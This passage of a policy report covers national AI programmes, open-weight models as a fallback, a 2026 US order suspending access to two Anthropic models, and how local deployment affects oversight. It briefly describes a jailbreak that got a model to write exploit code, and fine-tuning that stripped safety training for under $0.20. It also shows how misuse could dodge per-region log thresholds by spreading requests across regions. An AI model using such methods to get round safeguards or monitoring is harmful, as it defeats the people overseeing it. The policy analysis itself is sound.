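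The researchers also estimate how much of the world's computing capacity the US government could claim authority over. About 54 percent is in the United States, and if American companies operate 48 percent of the rest, the total is 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48, or about 76 percent. This calculation treats a dollar of investment as a fixed amount of computing and assumes that the sample is representative. Public information on Chinese projects is scarce, so the true figure may be lower.

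Some of the projects may never open. About 12 percent had reported setbacks, such as delays, cancellations or difficulty finding customers. The rate was 25 percent in France and 36 percent in Russia.

### What governments are paying for

Computing infrastructure accounts for 59 percent of the projects in the CNAS index, models for 32 percent and data for 9 percent. The table compares eight projects that differ in what the country gets.

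| Project | What it provides | Scale | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | Computing capacity | Four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each | Planned, as of mid-2026 |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | Computing capacity for research | £225 million, 5,448 Nvidia chips | Running since July 2025 |
| Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud | Capacity for government and regulated industries | $3.54 billion, more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs | Running |
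| IndiaAI Mission | Computing capacity and national models | About $1.14 billion | Sarvam's models launched in February 2026 |
| A.X K1, South Korea | A national model | Up to 1,536 Nvidia GPUs for training | Open weights, listed from December 2025 |
| Apertus, Switzerland | A national model | Up to 70 billion parameters | Open weights since September 2025 |
| Stargate UAE | OpenAI's models on local computers | One gigawatt, on a planned five-gigawatt campus | First 200 megawatts due in 2026 |
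| Stargate UK | OpenAI's models on local computers | Up to 8,000 Nvidia GPUs at first | Shelved by July 2026 |

The gigafactories are part of InvestAI, an EU programme that aims to raise €200 billion. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that Europe will still have to import the chips and that its industry pays roughly twice the American price for electricity. By their figures, one American site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has about 550,000 chips, more than five gigafactories would have combined.

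Public supercomputers may not help a hospital that summarizes discharge letters every day, because it needs a service that is always available. Isambard-AI is for research, and according to CNAS, academic and industrial researchers get time on Adastra2, an extension of a French supercomputer, through a national allocation scheme.

Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud is closer to that, but the American company Oracle operates it. The cloud's budget works out at up to $885,000 per GPU, many times the price of the chip, so most of the money is probably for other things.

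India pays for both computing and models. Singh and Sengupta describe the IndiaAI Mission as state-backed computing infrastructure combined with multilingual tools from private companies. One of these companies, Sarvam, received access to 4,096 Nvidia H100 GPUs and showed its models at a summit in Delhi in February 2026. Stanford HAI summarizes its promise to users as a voice assistant that processes their speech on an Indian server, under Indian law, with a model that understands their dialect.

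South Korea funds several companies and makes them compete. Its science ministry chose five teams in August 2025 and dropped two in January 2026. One of them, Naver Cloud, had used parts of Alibaba's Qwen in a model that was supposed to be Korean from the ground up. SK Telecom, which leads one of the remaining teams, trained A.X K1 from scratch on about 10 trillion tokens, mainly in Korean and English. SK Telecom bought its own GPUs, and the government has not disclosed how much of the cost it covered. Anyone may download, modify and sell the model under an Apache 2.0 license.

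### OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI offers governments access to its closed models through OpenAI for Countries, which it launched in May 2025 as the international arm of Stargate, its American data center project. Partner countries get versions of the models adapted to their languages and public services, and some also get data centers that can run the models locally. The countries cannot inspect the models or retrain them independently.

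Stanford HAI found 18 of these initiatives under way in June 2026. About half involved Stargate, and six covered only education. Some countries contribute resources as well as money. Iceland, for example, provided high-quality Icelandic-language data.

The UAE was the first major Stargate partner, despite OpenAI's promise to spread "democratic AI". OpenAI argues that working with non-democratic governments can make them more liberal. The partnership has not brought OpenAI's newest models into the country, so customers there who need local inference still have to use older or smaller ones.

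Britain's experience shows how much national computing plans can depend on a company's decisions. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI shelved Stargate UK unilaterally and also distanced itself from large projects in Norway and the United States, perhaps to show financial discipline before going public. Britain's government-funded Isambard-AI did not depend on OpenAI's decision.

### The cost of training a frontier model

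Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run have become 3.5 times more expensive every year since 2020. Woodward and Rogoyski write that a single run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if that trend continues. Developers also pay for research staff, who account for between a quarter and a half of total development costs.

Training at this scale takes a large cluster. Woodward and Rogoyski quote a consultancy's estimate that 100,000 GPUs cost $3 billion to $5 billion and need 130 to 180 megawatts of power. They also put a one-gigawatt data center at almost $40 billion. At that rate, 130 to 180 megawatts would cost $5 billion to $7 billion. The consultancy's lower estimate may leave out some building and electrical work. By its ratio of GPUs to power, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE could run 110,000 to 150,000 GPUs,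 somewhat more than one European gigafactory would have.

SK Telecom trained A.X K1 on a smaller budget. It started with 1,024 GPUs, ended with 1,536 and trained for about 73 days, or between 1.8 and 2.7 million GPU-hours. At the reserved price quoted earlier, $37.56 an hour for eight H100s, renting that much time would cost about $8 million to $13 million. SK Telecom used H200s, a newer chip, so the real cost was probably higher. The estimate also excludes data, staff and failed experiments.

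The amount of computation can be estimated in another way. A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion of them for each token. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that put export controls on the most advanced closed models, using a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations to identify them. It rescinded the rule four months later.

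A country with a small budget can match an old frontier model if it waits. Better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, according to research that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. If nothing else changed, a country that could spend $100 million on a training run would have to wait about 27 months to match a model that cost $1 billion to train. With $10 million, it would have to wait about 53 months. Cheaper hardware would shorten both waits, but frontier models would keep improving in the meantime.

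### How national models compare

CNAS says that all the national models trained from scratch "lag far behind" the frontier. It bases this on their size rather than on test scores. About two thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. A well-trained small model can beat a larger, older one, but a gap this large is hard to make up.

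National models do best on narrower tasks. The Swiss canton of Ticino, which cannot send its confidential documents abroad, fine-tuned Apertus to translate them. CNAS reports that the fine-tuned model translates them better than Meta's Llama Scout. But Llama Scout is an open-weight model from April 2025, so the comparison does not show how Apertus would do against a current Claude or GPT model.

National programmes have another opening in languages with less text online. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, cite reports that Singapore's SEA-LION outperforms leading corporate models in Indonesian languages. They also write that OpenAI's GPT-4 spurred efforts to build Korean models when it described the islands of Dokdo as disputed between South Korea and Japan, contradicting the South Korean government's position. A government that wants a model to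 repeat its view of a territorial dispute is seeking control over content, which is separate from the model's ability in Korean and which a language benchmark would not measure.

A country can get a model that works better in its national language without training one from scratch. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that fine-tuning an open-weight model for this purpose costs a few million dollars. Most governments with a model project take a similar approach. Of the 25 projects with a base model disclosed to CNAS or the public, 14 used Meta's Llama. Chinese models, which were rarely used before 2025, are now the basis for projects in six countries, including Egypt, Thailand and the UAE.

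### Open-weight models as a fallback

The best open-weight models are much closer to the frontier than the national ones, though estimates of the gap differ.

- **DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall:** about eight months behind the leading American models, in tests that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran in April 2026. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported the result.
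- **DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, on cybersecurity:** four to seven months behind, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The British institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.
- **Kimi K3, overall:** at least four months behind and more likely six, in the judgment of the blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*.

Others think Kimi K3 has almost closed the gap. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cites a ranking by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, in which only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked higher. These views are compatible, because a model can rank third and still be months behind the first. thezvi also suspects that Kimi K3 does better on benchmarks than in practical use. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable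 5.2, so the gap may have widened again.

The British institute and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3's cybersecurity skills in July 2026. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, the most capable earlier open-weight model in this field, but significantly worse than the best closed models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive tasks. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their maximum capability, so the results do not show how those models would respond to an ordinary customer. The testers call the assessment preliminary because it covered few tests, and the simulated network had no one defending it.

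Kimi K3 is a strong fallback for a government that fears losing access to American models, but it has a safety problem. Moonshot published the weights under a custom license, according to TechInformed, and anyone who has them can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. A ministry that runs it would need its own filters and monitoring.

Running Kimi K3 would also take five machines with eight H100s each, because the model takes up 2,800 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Renting them at the reserved price used above would cost about $1.6 million a year for a single copy, with no spare in case a machine fails. A health ministry could afford this for a whole hospital system, but a single hospital would probably choose a smaller model. A.X K1 would just fit on one of these machines.

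The supply of open-weight models is not guaranteed either. China could stop its companies from publishing new ones, and in July 2026 there were reports that the United States was considering limits on access to Chinese models. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own lawfully obtained copies and the machines to run them. Those copies would remain available, though they would slowly fall behind newer models.

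### Arguments for and against the programmes

Events have supported the continuity argument more than any other. CNAS (2026) wrote in February that many countries were hedging against Washington restricting access, and in June an American order led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. But how well a country is protected depends on what it bought. A data center that runs only OpenAI's models would have nothing to run if OpenAI had to withdraw them, while one that runs an open-weight model could keep running it.

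Critics point out that national computing programmes still rely on American chips. CNAS finds that Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45 percent of infrastructure projects, and that building national data centers to escape American clouds only moves the dependence to another layer. However, if the United States stopped selling chips to a country, the GPUs already installed would keep working for years, whereas access to a closed model over the internet can end the same day.

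Programmes may also give a country more bargaining power, though the UAE's experience is mixed. It has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, but it accepted export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for American chips. Smaller countries have less to offer. The US government appears to have noticed the demand from abroad. In April 2026 the Commerce Department opened applications for a programme that supports American companies selling complete AI packages to other countries. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) argues that the programme's success may depend on addressing buyers' wish for sovereignty. If so, buyers would have some leverage over the terms, though not over the supply.

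Yew and colleagues are more skeptical about such deals. They compare them to the concessions held by American and British oil companies in the 20th-century Middle East, where a state could own the territory but have little say over what happened on it. They concede that the comparison is imperfect, because oil companies came to extract a resource, whereas AI companies say they are bringing one. They suggest measuring how much technology a deal transfers to the host country. By that standard, a project that trains local engineers to run open-weight models would score higher than one that supplies access to ChatGPT.

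The industrial argument for these programmes is that domestic companies need GPUs or specialized models. Stanford HAI says that many sovereignty initiatives give local developers their first real access to GPUs, after years "at the back of the line". South Korea has a project to develop a model for shipbuilding, and Taiwan has one for finance. These industries have data that foreign developers lack, so a national model might be useful to them even if its general capabilities are well behind the frontier.

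Many governments may be neglecting that data. In the first half of 2026, 80 percent of new projects in the CNAS index were for infrastructure and 5 percent were for data. Singh and Sengupta use a simple model to explain why this could be a mistake. In the model, a country's control over its AI models depends partly on its data capacity multiplied by its computing capacity, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A country with 0.8 for computing and 0.1 for data gets a product of 0.08. If it had 0.45 for each, the product would be about 0.20. The formula is an assumption, but it reflects a real problem, since GPUs are of little use to a shipbuilding model without records from shipyards.

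The case against national programmes is strongest for training a general-purpose model from scratch. Woodward and Rogoyski consider frontier training out of reach for countries that start with little capability, and think that trying would take money from more useful security measures. They recommend spending tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars on domestic machines that run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure. They also recommend spending tens of millions a year on people who can test and adapt those models. The arithmetic above supports their view. A country with $10 million for a training run would take more than four years to match a frontier model, but it could download an open-weight model that is less than a year behind.

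Some governments will want to train their own models. CNAS reports that more countries are training from scratch because they fear losing foreign suppliers. A government that does so gains engineers who know how to train a model, full knowledge of the training data and a model that no foreign license covers. These benefits are reasonable to pay for if the government does not expect the model to replace Claude or GPT.

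Brookings (2026) argues that no country can separate itself entirely from the research, supply chains and data that AI depends on. This is an argument against self-sufficiency, which few of the programmes described here aim for. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that countries need not choose between full sovereignty and full openness, and that policymakers should decide which parts of the system they most need to control.

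A national model also needs users, but none of the programmes described here appears to require public bodies to use its model. The four levels in the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act concern the ownership and location of infrastructure, as Huynh notes, so they would not require a hospital to use a national model. Ticino's translators use Apertus because it is good enough for their documents and can stay under the canton's control.

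## When the supplier's government cuts off access

Customers can lose access to a closed model overnight if the developer's government restricts it, wherever they keep their data. On Friday 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company not to give foreign nationals access to them. By that night nobody, including Americans, could use either model. The two share one underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos has fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

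### A license requirement that worked as a ban

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* describes an order to suspend all access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, written before the directive's text was public, points instead to "is-informed" letters, in which Commerce privately tells a company that it needs an export license for a particular activity. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for chip sales to China, but never so broadly.

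The published letter supports that reading. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick telling Anthropic to apply for a license before exporting or transferring the models to any destination or any "foreign person". The export rules exclude permanent residents of the United States from that term. Anthropic had no license, so the requirement was effectively a ban as soon as it came into force.

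Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

### The government's reasons

iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick's legal ground was the risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could obtain the models. He did not explain in the letter what those users might do with the models.

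Officials told the press more specifically that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government's position is that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and it refused. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official added that the model had to stay locked until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. That reason would apply to any model with similar skills, even if its safeguards worked.

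Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes how serious the jailbreak was. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tried the exploit task on eight other models, and all of them, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company stood to benefit from that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position.

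Commerce did not publish a technical evaluation with the order. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked for the evidence behind the order and the criteria for lifting the restriction. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export control agency, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risk. He also said that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

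### How the models came back

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he let approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5. He kept the right to change the list of approved organizations at any time, and Fable stayed restricted.

Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Commerce's testing center, CAISI, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong.

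On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists the commitments Lutnick cited: Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on release standards, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reinstate the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Fable returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, but customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had to wait for those platforms to restore it.

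### Whether using a model abroad is an export

Rozenshtein considers the order's legal basis plausible and distinguishes three things that Commerce might control. A model's parameters are the easiest to fit into export law because they are the technology itself. Some outputs might also qualify, such as information needed to build a controlled cyberweapon. Access to the running model is the hardest to fit because the user receives an answer but not the parameters or source code.

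BIS itself had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software from abroad is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that power.

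Commerce could argue that access gives away the technology indirectly through distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that programmers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, but giving that program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export under the rules. The comparison is reasonable, but Anthropic has weakened it by warning that DeepSeek and others have copied its models' abilities through distillation.

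The order's worldwide scope is harder to defend. The military intelligence rule that Lutnick cited applies to a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but his order also covered Britons and Canadians.

No court ruled on BIS's theory, so BIS can use it again. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion.

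### What each form of localization would have preserved

The order depended on who used the model, regardless of where it ran. A German researcher in California and a hospital in Frankfurt both lost access. To compare the forms of localization, suppose that a European cloud operator and a sealed ministry data center had each held its own copy of Fable 5.

| Form | Working the next day? | For how long | Legal position |
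|---|---|---|---|
| European regional endpoint | No | Not applicable | Anthropic needed a license for foreign users, on a disputed theory |
| Cloud run by a European operator | Probably | Until the contract, license or supporting software lapsed | Existing copy unclear; new versions needed a license |
| Air-gapped copy | Yes | Until the license expired, if it had an expiry date | Existing copy unclear; new versions needed a license |
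| Downloaded open-weight model | Yes | Indefinitely | Outside the order |

AWS offered Fable 5 with processing kept in the EU, but this would not have helped the hospital. As Woodward and Rogoyski explain, the duty to comply fell on the model's supplier, so customers of every cloud platform lost access at the same time. Machines in the hospital's own building would probably have stopped too if AWS managed them, as it does in its AI Factories.

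A European operator with its own copy could have kept serving the version it had on 12 June. Doubts about whether remote access counts as an export would not have helped it get updates, because sending parameters abroad is the clearest case of an export. Anthropic would have needed a license even to deliver a safety fix that changed the parameters. The ministry would have been in the same position.

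It is less clear whether they could lawfully have kept using the copies they already held. Lutnick addressed the letter to Anthropic and required a license before any new export or transfer, so on a plain reading both could have continued using their copies. But passing the ministry's copy to another German agency might have counted as a transfer within the country, and giving a French engineer access to the parameters might have counted as a re-export to France. BIS could also have tried to stop continued use with a further order.

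The letter named only Anthropic's two models. The export rules also exempt software that is already widely available, which should cover most open-weight models. The order would not have affected a hospital running such a model on its own server.

### Who was admitted to restricted models

Foreign organizations waited longer for Mythos than for Fable. *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access*, an article by the software company SoftwareSeni and not the strongest source, reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received access only 11 days before the order cut it off. In September, Euronews reported that the EU had obtained Anthropic's most powerful model "three months later", which would fit that account.

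On 26 June, Lutnick approved only American organizations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. A French engineer at an approved American power company could therefore use Mythos, but a French power company could not. On 30 June, with the license requirement gone, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government to readmit its international partners.

Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release, but Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* reports that President Trump refused Prime Minister Keir Starmer's request for an exemption.

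OpenAI had already limited GPT-5.5 Cyber to selected organizations, and it released GPT-5.6 in stages at the government's request. On 26 June it gave the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials, and said wider access would follow within weeks. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes the partners as government-approved. A company in Munich could not have joined that group by paying for access or by keeping its data in Germany.

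### American conditions on chips

A government that runs its own models still needs chips, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the conditions for exporting them in November. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

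Amazon could therefore equip a data center in Jakarta without the license that an Indonesian company would need. An Indonesian sovereignty rule requires ministries to process their data in the country, and the American license requirement makes that rule easier to meet with a foreign-owned cloud than with an Indonesian-owned one.

Exporters also need a license to supply any overseas data center that sells significant remote computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. A national data center that wanted Chinese customers to help cover its costs might have to choose between those customers and its next shipment of chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule also restores earlier license requirements for several groups of countries, including the UAE.

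Here BIS controls the shipment of the chips, not their remote use, so it avoids the legal question that the Anthropic letter raised. The rule also formally rescinds the January 2025 controls on closed models' parameters, which BIS never enforced. Those controls had at least given developers a published threshold, which Lutnick's letter lacked.

The American AI exports programme supports sales of complete AI packages abroad. A country that buys American chips, cloud services and models together still depends on the US government's continued consent for all three.

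### What an 18-day suspension justifies

Woodward and Rogoyski take the episode as proof that access to frontier models is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, even from allies. They report that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, rejects the claim that this was a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. The facts support Christakis on motive, since the order covered every country and affected Americans too, but a hospital that loses its model suffers the same harm whether or not the order was meant to target Europe.

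Most customers probably lost little. The German hospital could have moved its summaries to Opus 4.8 the same evening if its provider ran that model in Europe, though the switch would have taken some work. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to check data restrictions and validation requirements before sending work to a substitute.

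Renting the 40 GPUs needed to run one copy of Kimi K3 as a fallback would cost about $1.6 million a year, by the estimate in the previous section. If the copy were used only during one 18-day suspension a year, each day of use would cost about $90,000. Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors, which would raise that to roughly $145,000 a day. A hospital would not pay that much to avoid using a somewhat weaker Claude model for 18 days, but a national cybersecurity agency might if it were in the middle of an attack. The cost per day would fall if the copy were also used for everyday work.

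Lutnick had imposed the suspension "until further notice", so nobody knew on 12 June that it would last 18 days. Another order could cover every Claude model. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the government's voluntary process for new releases. Woodward and Rogoyski expect governments to reuse a power that has worked once, though they concede that they are generalizing from a single case.

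A future order might also be worse for foreign users. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality. If the company can identify foreign users, it will not need to cut off Americans as well, and American customers will have less reason to object.

The episode is therefore a good reason to keep a tested fallback, at least for services that cannot tolerate an interruption. It does little to justify training a national frontier model, because a downloaded open-weight model would have kept working after the order at a small fraction of the cost.

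### Negotiated access guarantees

Woodward and Rogoyski propose that dependent countries, alone or in groups, negotiate access as they negotiate security of supply for energy and defense. The United States would publish its criteria for restrictions, consult in advance, exempt allies and offer remedies. Export packages would include enforceable guarantees of continuity and the right to buy a fallback.

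Their own historical example, GPS, shows the limits of such promises. The United States stopped degrading the civilian signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Despite decades of alliance with the United States, Europe built its own system, Galileo, because no assurance was fully credible.

Other proposals would make a shutdown less likely or less damaging. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners that would rate jailbreaks by how much capability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, and how easy they are to use and to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, the jailbreak Amazon found would score low on added capability. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government lacks both a trusted process for evaluating such risks and proportionate remedies.

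Spencer Fane recommends contracts that provide for notice, lower fees and help with moving to another model if the supplier suspends access, and a right to terminate if the suspension continues. These terms divide the cost of an interruption, but they cannot oblige a supplier to defy an export order. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest any order to suspend their European services, but a supplier with 90 minutes to comply would probably have to shut the service down before a judge could hear the case.

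Advance consultation would be the hardest guarantee to keep, because officials who believe a danger is immediate will not want to wait. An exemption for named allied organizations, such as hospitals, power companies and cybersecurity agencies, looks more practical. Anthropic would not have to check every user's nationality, and Commerce has already granted such an exemption to American organizations.

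## Whether localization helps or hinders oversight

The US government could stop Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours because their developer is an American company. Other governments have no such hold over Anthropic or OpenAI, and some may hope to gain one by requiring models to run on local machines. Whether that works depends on what the overseer has to do. Overseeing an AI system takes four abilities:

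1. to know which models run where
2. to inspect the models and the records of their use
3. to detect misuse and incidents
4. to stop a deployment

Regional endpoints, sovereign clouds, air-gapped systems and locally run open-weight models all keep inference in the country, but they differ in who can oversee the model's use. An arrangement that helps a German regulator may leave the developer unable to see how the model is being used.

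### Cloud companies as intermediaries

A government can send inspectors into a data center within its borders, order the operator to preserve its logs and, if the operator refuses, fine it or seize the machines. Getting records from abroad can take much longer. In July 2026, the Canadian authorities were still trying to enforce an April 2024 order in the OVHcloud case.

Inspectors would still struggle to tell by themselves what a hall full of GPUs is being used for. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies handle much of the oversight. Banks already keep records, check customers' identities and block illicit payments on the state's behalf. A cloud company could similarly protect the models on its machines from theft, record how much computing power each customer uses, verify what customers report about their work, and cut off those who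 break the rules.

Cloud companies could probably use the billing records and basic hardware data they already hold to work out whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much computation the job has used. But Heim and colleagues say that without access to the customer's code and data, a cloud company could not check what data went into a model or whether the customer had run a particular safety test.

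Suppose a company in Munich rents 40 GPUs in a Frankfurt data center to run one copy of Kimi K3. The data center operator knows who pays, can see that the GPUs are busy during office hours, and could probably infer that they are running a model rather than training one. It cannot easily tell that the model is Kimi K3, or whether the prompts concern hospital letters or malware. A German regulator could therefore learn from the operator where someone is probably running a large model, but not much about what the model is doing.

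These roles are still mostly a proposal. A 2023 American executive order would have made cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Heim and colleagues warn that AI developers could move their work to countries with laxer rules unless many governments adopt the scheme. If American cloud companies kept records for American regulators, foreign public bodies would also have one more reason to buy a sovereign cloud instead.

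The proposal concerns the companies that run data centers rather than the buildings, so it does not strictly require local data centers. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* develops this point for American policymakers. Export controls work only before a chip leaves the country, but Washington could use American operators to regulate chips already in data centers abroad. Counting only American and Chinese operators, the review finds only American ones in 26 countries, only Chinese ones in eight, and both in five. Since foreign operators also answer to their home governments, a host government that wants a dependable record keeper has some reason to prefer a domestic operator.

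### What providers can already track and stop

Heim and colleagues took many of their examples from training, but residency rules mostly affect inference. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for overseeing inference, several of which concern location.

Providers can restrict inference to a territory and track which region handled each request, but these records show where the provider admitted and routed the request, not which processor ran it. When Anthropic's API returns the United States as the region where a request ran, an auditor has to trust Anthropic's report. Remote attestation by the chip could give stronger evidence, but none of the four providers in Ansari's survey offers it for its hosted models, and Ansari expects that to take two or three years.

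In at least one case, localization gives an inspector better records. Customers who use another developer's model, such as Claude, on Google's platform can log whole requests and replies only through a regional endpoint, not a multi-region or global one. Google writes the log to a table that the customer owns, so a hospital using a regional endpoint could show its regulator what its doctors had asked.

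A provider can restrict where requests run and still apply its other controls across all locations. Anthropic counts US-only and globally routed requests against the same usage limits, so a customer cannot get a larger allowance by splitting its traffic between them. Providers can also slow down, suspend or close an account wherever its requests run.

Ansari rates 13 of these 20 tools as adequate against a user with few resources, but only three as adequate against an intelligence service or a sophisticated criminal network. If a state runs the system itself, Ansari rates none as adequate, three as partially helpful and 17 as ineffective. These ratings are one researcher's judgments. A second rater checked only the technical readiness of seven tools and agreed exactly on five.

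Localization's effect on the oversight of states matters most for sovereign systems. A German inspector can check a hospital that runs its own model, but when a defense ministry runs one on an air-gapped system, the state is overseeing itself. Its parliament, courts and auditors may do this well or badly, but the developer and the cloud company can do little to help them.

### What localization can take away

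A provider that has to keep each region's logs in that region may miss a pattern that crosses regions. Suppose its software raises an alarm after 50 requests for reviews praising the same hotel. Someone who wants 400 fake reviews could open accounts in ten regions and request 40 in each, and no region's log would reach the threshold.

A provider that has to keep logs in separate regions could still look for misuse across them by comparing counts or other short summaries, without moving the text. OpenAI's residency commitment does not cover classifier results, so OpenAI may already be free to combine those. Level 2 of the EU's proposed cloud law would apparently rule out this workaround for European public bodies. Separate logs could in principle hide misuse, but any estimate of how much is a guess without published detection rates for pooled and separate logs.

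The United States has roughly three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15 percent, according to Epoch AI figures that Gomes (2026) cites in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. If residency rules spread inference over more countries, more governments will have something to inspect, but each will see a smaller part of what a given developer's customers are doing.

Every site that holds a closed model's parameters is another place to steal them from. If each site had an independent 1 percent chance of a theft in any year, a developer's annual risk of at least one theft would be about 10 percent with ten sites and about 26 percent with 30. The 1 percent is illustrative, and in practice one badly guarded site could add more risk than all the others.

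Like localization, global routing requires copies of a model's weights in many places, so a regional endpoint in a data center that already holds the model adds little or no risk of theft. A sealed copy in a foreign government's ministry adds some risk, because the developer cannot monitor the building. Encryption and confidential computing reduce it. Open-weight models do not carry this risk, since anyone can download the weights.

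The evidence is stronger for the concern about less monitoring by the developer. It includes the government tests of Kimi K3 and an experiment, described by Gomes, in which researchers undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples for less than $0.20.

The researchers did this to Meta's open-weight Llama 2 and, through OpenAI's own API, to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Closed models can therefore have the same weakness if their developers let customers fine-tune them. OpenAI can respond by closing the customer's account, but Meta has no similar way to withdraw a modified copy of Llama from someone else's server.

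Local overseers can replace some of this monitoring. If the German hospital runs an open-weight model on a rented cloud, the cloud operator still knows who the customer is and can switch off the machines. If the hospital runs the model on its own machines, a regulator could require it to keep logs and could inspect them. Hospitals are easy to find and have a lot to lose if they break the rules. The people most likely to misuse an open-weight model can download it regardless of the rules for hospitals, so residency rules probably account for only a small part of the gap in monitoring.

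Staff who cannot use a monitored model may turn to an unmonitored one. Gomes argues that restrictions have this effect when there is no supervised alternative, and cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner. Of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

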